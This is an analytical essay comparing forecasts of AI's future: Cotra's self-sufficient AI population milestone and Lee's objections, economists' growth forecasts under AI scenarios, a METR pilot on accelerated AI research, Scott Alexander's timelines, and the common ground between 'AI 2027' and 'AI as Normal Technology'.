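In January 2026 Cotra proposed a self-sufficient AI population as a milestone whose definition would be harder to weaken than AGI's. An AI population is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

This requires a lot of physical work. To avoid powering down, the AIs would have to use robots to maintain the power supply, the chips and the buildings that house them. To keep growing, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch those into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over time they would need to find new raw materials, cope with pollution from their own industry and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

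The milestone depends on deployment as well as capability. AI that could run power stations would still fail Cotra's test if people were running all of them. Cotra sees this dependence on deployment as an advantage. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and she expects regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks to add no more than a couple of years. She thinks anyone who doubts this has an important disagreement with her.

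Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten, by early 2036. She expects that many people who say AGI is already here would find this forecast absurd, which she thinks is a good reason to ask about self-sufficiency. Someone can agree that AGI is near while picturing a good chatbot, but it is much harder to misread a question about whether robots could run the mines if all humans were dead.

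The journalist Timothy B. Lee does find her date far too early. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, debated the milestone directly:

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Within 10 years | 50 years |
| Chance within 20 years | Over 50% | Under 10% |
| Chance it never happens | Not given | 10–20% |

They seem to agree much more about AI's future cognitive abilities. Cotra recalled Lee saying that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. They disagree mostly about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because their AI is poor, while Lee thinks their bodies are far from good enough too. He doubts that robot hands will match human touch soon, and points out that a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week can't replace a human body that works for decades. Even with a good prototype, he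 would expect it to take another 10 to 20 years to reach between 100 million and a billion cheap, reliable robots.

That estimate is plausible if production grows steadily. Cotra said factories make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, they would have built about 10 million after ten years, 100 million after 13 and a billion after nearly 17. For Cotra to be right about 2036, production would have to grow faster, fewer robots would have to be enough, or AI would have to find an alternative to humanoid robots. She takes the last possibility seriously because a superintelligent AI might design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

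Lee's other main reason is tacit knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on that knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that AI will get better at working things out by trial and error.

Cotra also suggested an easier milestone, in which AI runs everything but directs people who wear cameras and earpieces. Lee thought this would be possible at least a decade before robots could do all the work. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people might be enough, but Lee put the number in the tens of millions because a mine in Chile, for example, would need someone there to do the 1% of the job that its robots couldn't.

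The 40-year gap between Cotra and Lee is a within-domain disagreement in the sense that both are forecasting the date of the same milestone. But they disagree about more than how fast AI will improve, since much of Lee's case concerns the cost of making and repairing machines. They largely agree on what would change their minds. Both would watch the number, capabilities and cost of humanoid robots, and Cotra would move her dates later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years.

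### Economic growth under the same AI scenario

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked a question similar to the one Cotra and Lee debated. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

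Respondents read three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all of those that take a person five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people, but the scenarios didn't specify how widely people would use AI for that work.

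Everyone gave the probability of each scenario and forecast the American economy both overall and under each scenario. Economists gave the rapid scenario an average chance of 14%. These are the median forecasts for annual growth in 2045–49, with the range that the typical member of each group thought 80% likely in the rapid scenario:

| Group | Overall forecast | Rapid scenario | 80% range, rapid scenario |
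|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

The groups' forecasts differed more when everyone was told to assume the same rapid AI progress. The gap was 1.8 percentage points in that scenario, compared with half a point in their overall forecasts. The overall forecasts were closer partly because all the groups thought rapid progress unlikely, so their different views of its consequences had little effect.

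No group's median forecast is close to the 30% growth that some researchers have discussed. Economists expect growth slightly below the 4.06% average of 1951–73, even two decades after AI has overtaken people at most work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the economists cited the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips. Some who forecast the fastest growth doubted that the question would still make sense, because GDP might no longer be a relevant measure or the United States might no longer exist.

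Karger and colleagues then split the variance in economists' forecasts in two ways. One separates differences between scenarios from differences within a scenario, and the other separates each economist's own uncertainty from disagreement between economists. For growth in the five years to 2030, the four parts are:

| | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
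| Within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Disagreement among economists accounts for 16.4% of the total variance in their growth forecasts, and 98% of that disagreement is about growth within a given scenario. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 39.7% of the variance, compared with 0.2% for disagreement between scenarios. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of capable AI and much less about how soon it will arrive. Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, writing that the disagreement was "about the AI, not about the economics".

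The reason the last figure is so small is easy to see from the economists' answers. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario 6.7% or less and another quarter gave it 20% or more, a difference of 13.3 percentage points. The median forecast for growth to 2030 was 2.0% in the slow scenario and 3.3% in the rapid one. Moving 13.3 points of probability from slow to rapid therefore raises expected growth by only

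0.133 × (3.3 − 2.0) ≈ 0.17 percentage points

In the rapid scenario, the middle half of economists' growth forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%. If people think even very capable AI adds little to growth, their disagreement about when it will arrive can't affect their growth forecasts much.

Two features of the method probably exaggerate the contrast. First, Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios, although economists disagreed most about the slow one. A quarter gave it a probability of 16.8% or less, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. Economists who disagree about whether progress will be slow or moderate disagree about AI, but the calculation counts any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement within a scenario. Second, the scenarios stop in 2030. Two economists could both accept the rapid scenario but expect very different AI capabilities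 by 2050, and their forecasts for 2050 would differ partly for that reason.

The scenarios also bundle several domains, so economists given the same scenario could still have pictured different capabilities. One might have assumed the robots described in the rapid scenario, while another assumed excellent software and clumsy robots. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was limited, because people who departed from the descriptions usually did so in the same direction, towards faster cognitive progress and slower robotics. Such a shared assumption would lower everyone's growth forecasts without spreading them out much.

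The survey may also have missed the most extreme views. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, though some AI experts expected much more. They also suggest that the historical data shown beside each question may have kept forecasts close to past trends. The results are good evidence that economists disagree about the effects of AI, but weaker evidence about the views of people at AI companies who expect radical economic change.

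### Faster AI research and extreme events

In August 2025 METR reported on a small pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute that started one step earlier, from evidence that AI can do AI research. Eight experts on AI or on forecasting its progress and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. Such an acceleration would mean that in some two-year period before 2029, AI advanced as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

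The survey measured progress in effective compute, which counts both added computing power and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need only half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

The forecasters then supposed that tests had shown AI doing better than human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. The median answers were:

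| Group | Chance of threefold acceleration | Chance if AI wins at month-long projects |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 20.5% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 18% |

The gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Much of the original disagreement therefore seems to have been about whether AI would become that good at research. The experts may have barely changed their forecasts because they already expected such a result. Both groups thought they would learn little from success on RE-Bench, a set of research problems that take about a day, since many of them expected AI to master it by 2027.

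The groups still disagreed under some of the hypothetical findings. The experts in the pilot thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The groups also disagreed widely about how faster progress would affect the world. They estimated the probability of four extreme events, including global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. For every event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%, at least 36 times higher. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration in progress, so the experts' estimates remained many times higher.

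Some of this gap may still arise because the two groups had different capabilities in mind. In their written explanations, experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split on that. Superforecasters also doubted that AGI itself would have such effects, citing physical and technical barriers and human intervention. The pilot can't show how much each reason contributed. It had only 18 participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily change in a larger survey.

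### Scott Alexander's two dates

The blogger Scott Alexander forecasts capability and adoption separately in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates the "diffusion gap", the time from that point until AI actually does half of those jobs, with a 25% chance that it will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten.

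Adding the two medians puts widespread adoption at about 2044, though his true median may be somewhat later because both forecasts have long tails. The ten years between 2034 and 2044 are entirely the time he expects employers to take to start using the AI. Both milestones involve the same kind of work, and the later one even requires AI to do a smaller share of the jobs. A reader who saw him quoted on 2034 in one article and 2044 in another might wrongly assume that he had changed his mind or contradicted himself.

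Alexander thinks the wait could be long mostly because of regulation and the difficulty of changing how companies work. He thinks it could be short because AI can help install itself, doing the work of an IT department the company would otherwise have to hire. His median forecast for AI that outdoes the top human geniuses in 90% of fields is four years after AGI. So he expects AI will probably surpass the best people in most fields before employers have finished adopting AI that matches ordinary workers.

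Alexander also forecasts when something close to Cotra's measure will arrive: an AI that could produce a century of technological progress in a year if it controlled enough laboratories and factories. He gives a 25% chance of this within two years of AGI, 50% within ten and 75% within 50. He is therefore unsure which of Cotra's views is right, so we would know little about when he expects the world to be transformed even if he gave a precise date for AGI.

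### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025, two widely read works gave opposing views of AI's future. The "AI 2027" scenario described superintelligence arriving within a few years. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet had. Narayanan and Kapoor have written in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that it is hard to find a middle ground between the two.

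That July, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027", attended a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought authors from both sides together to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November.

The two sides first agreed to define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, handle new situations, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people can do just as well, but faster and more cheaply. Both then accepted that AI would be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that things would not be normal at all if people developed and deployed it within ten years. Part of the apparent conflict had come from one side describing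 the world before strong AGI and the other describing the world after it.

They also agreed that AI might match or beat experts on all the main benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI would not be making scientific discoveries independently by then. "AI 2027" only barely accepted the strong AGI forecast, since its authors' medians at the time ran from 2030 to 2035.

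Even with strong AGI defined, the authors disagreed about when it would arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date, but they expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Their forecast implies that strong AGI won't arrive before about 2075, at least four decades after the other authors' medians. The "AI 2027" authors expected AI to become reliable at everyday tasks within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought this would take much longer.

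The different dates reflect a disagreement about where strong AGI could come from. "AI 2027" predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a company can't build strong AGI in a laboratory, because the AI would need feedback from use in the real world, which takes time. They think capability and deployment can't be fully separated, so it makes little sense to ask when strong AGI will exist before anyone uses it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the ideas that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress.

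In 2025 the two sides struggled to find anything in the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, but they may now disagree about 2028. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project gave roughly even odds that AI better than top experts at virtually everything would exist before 2028, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.
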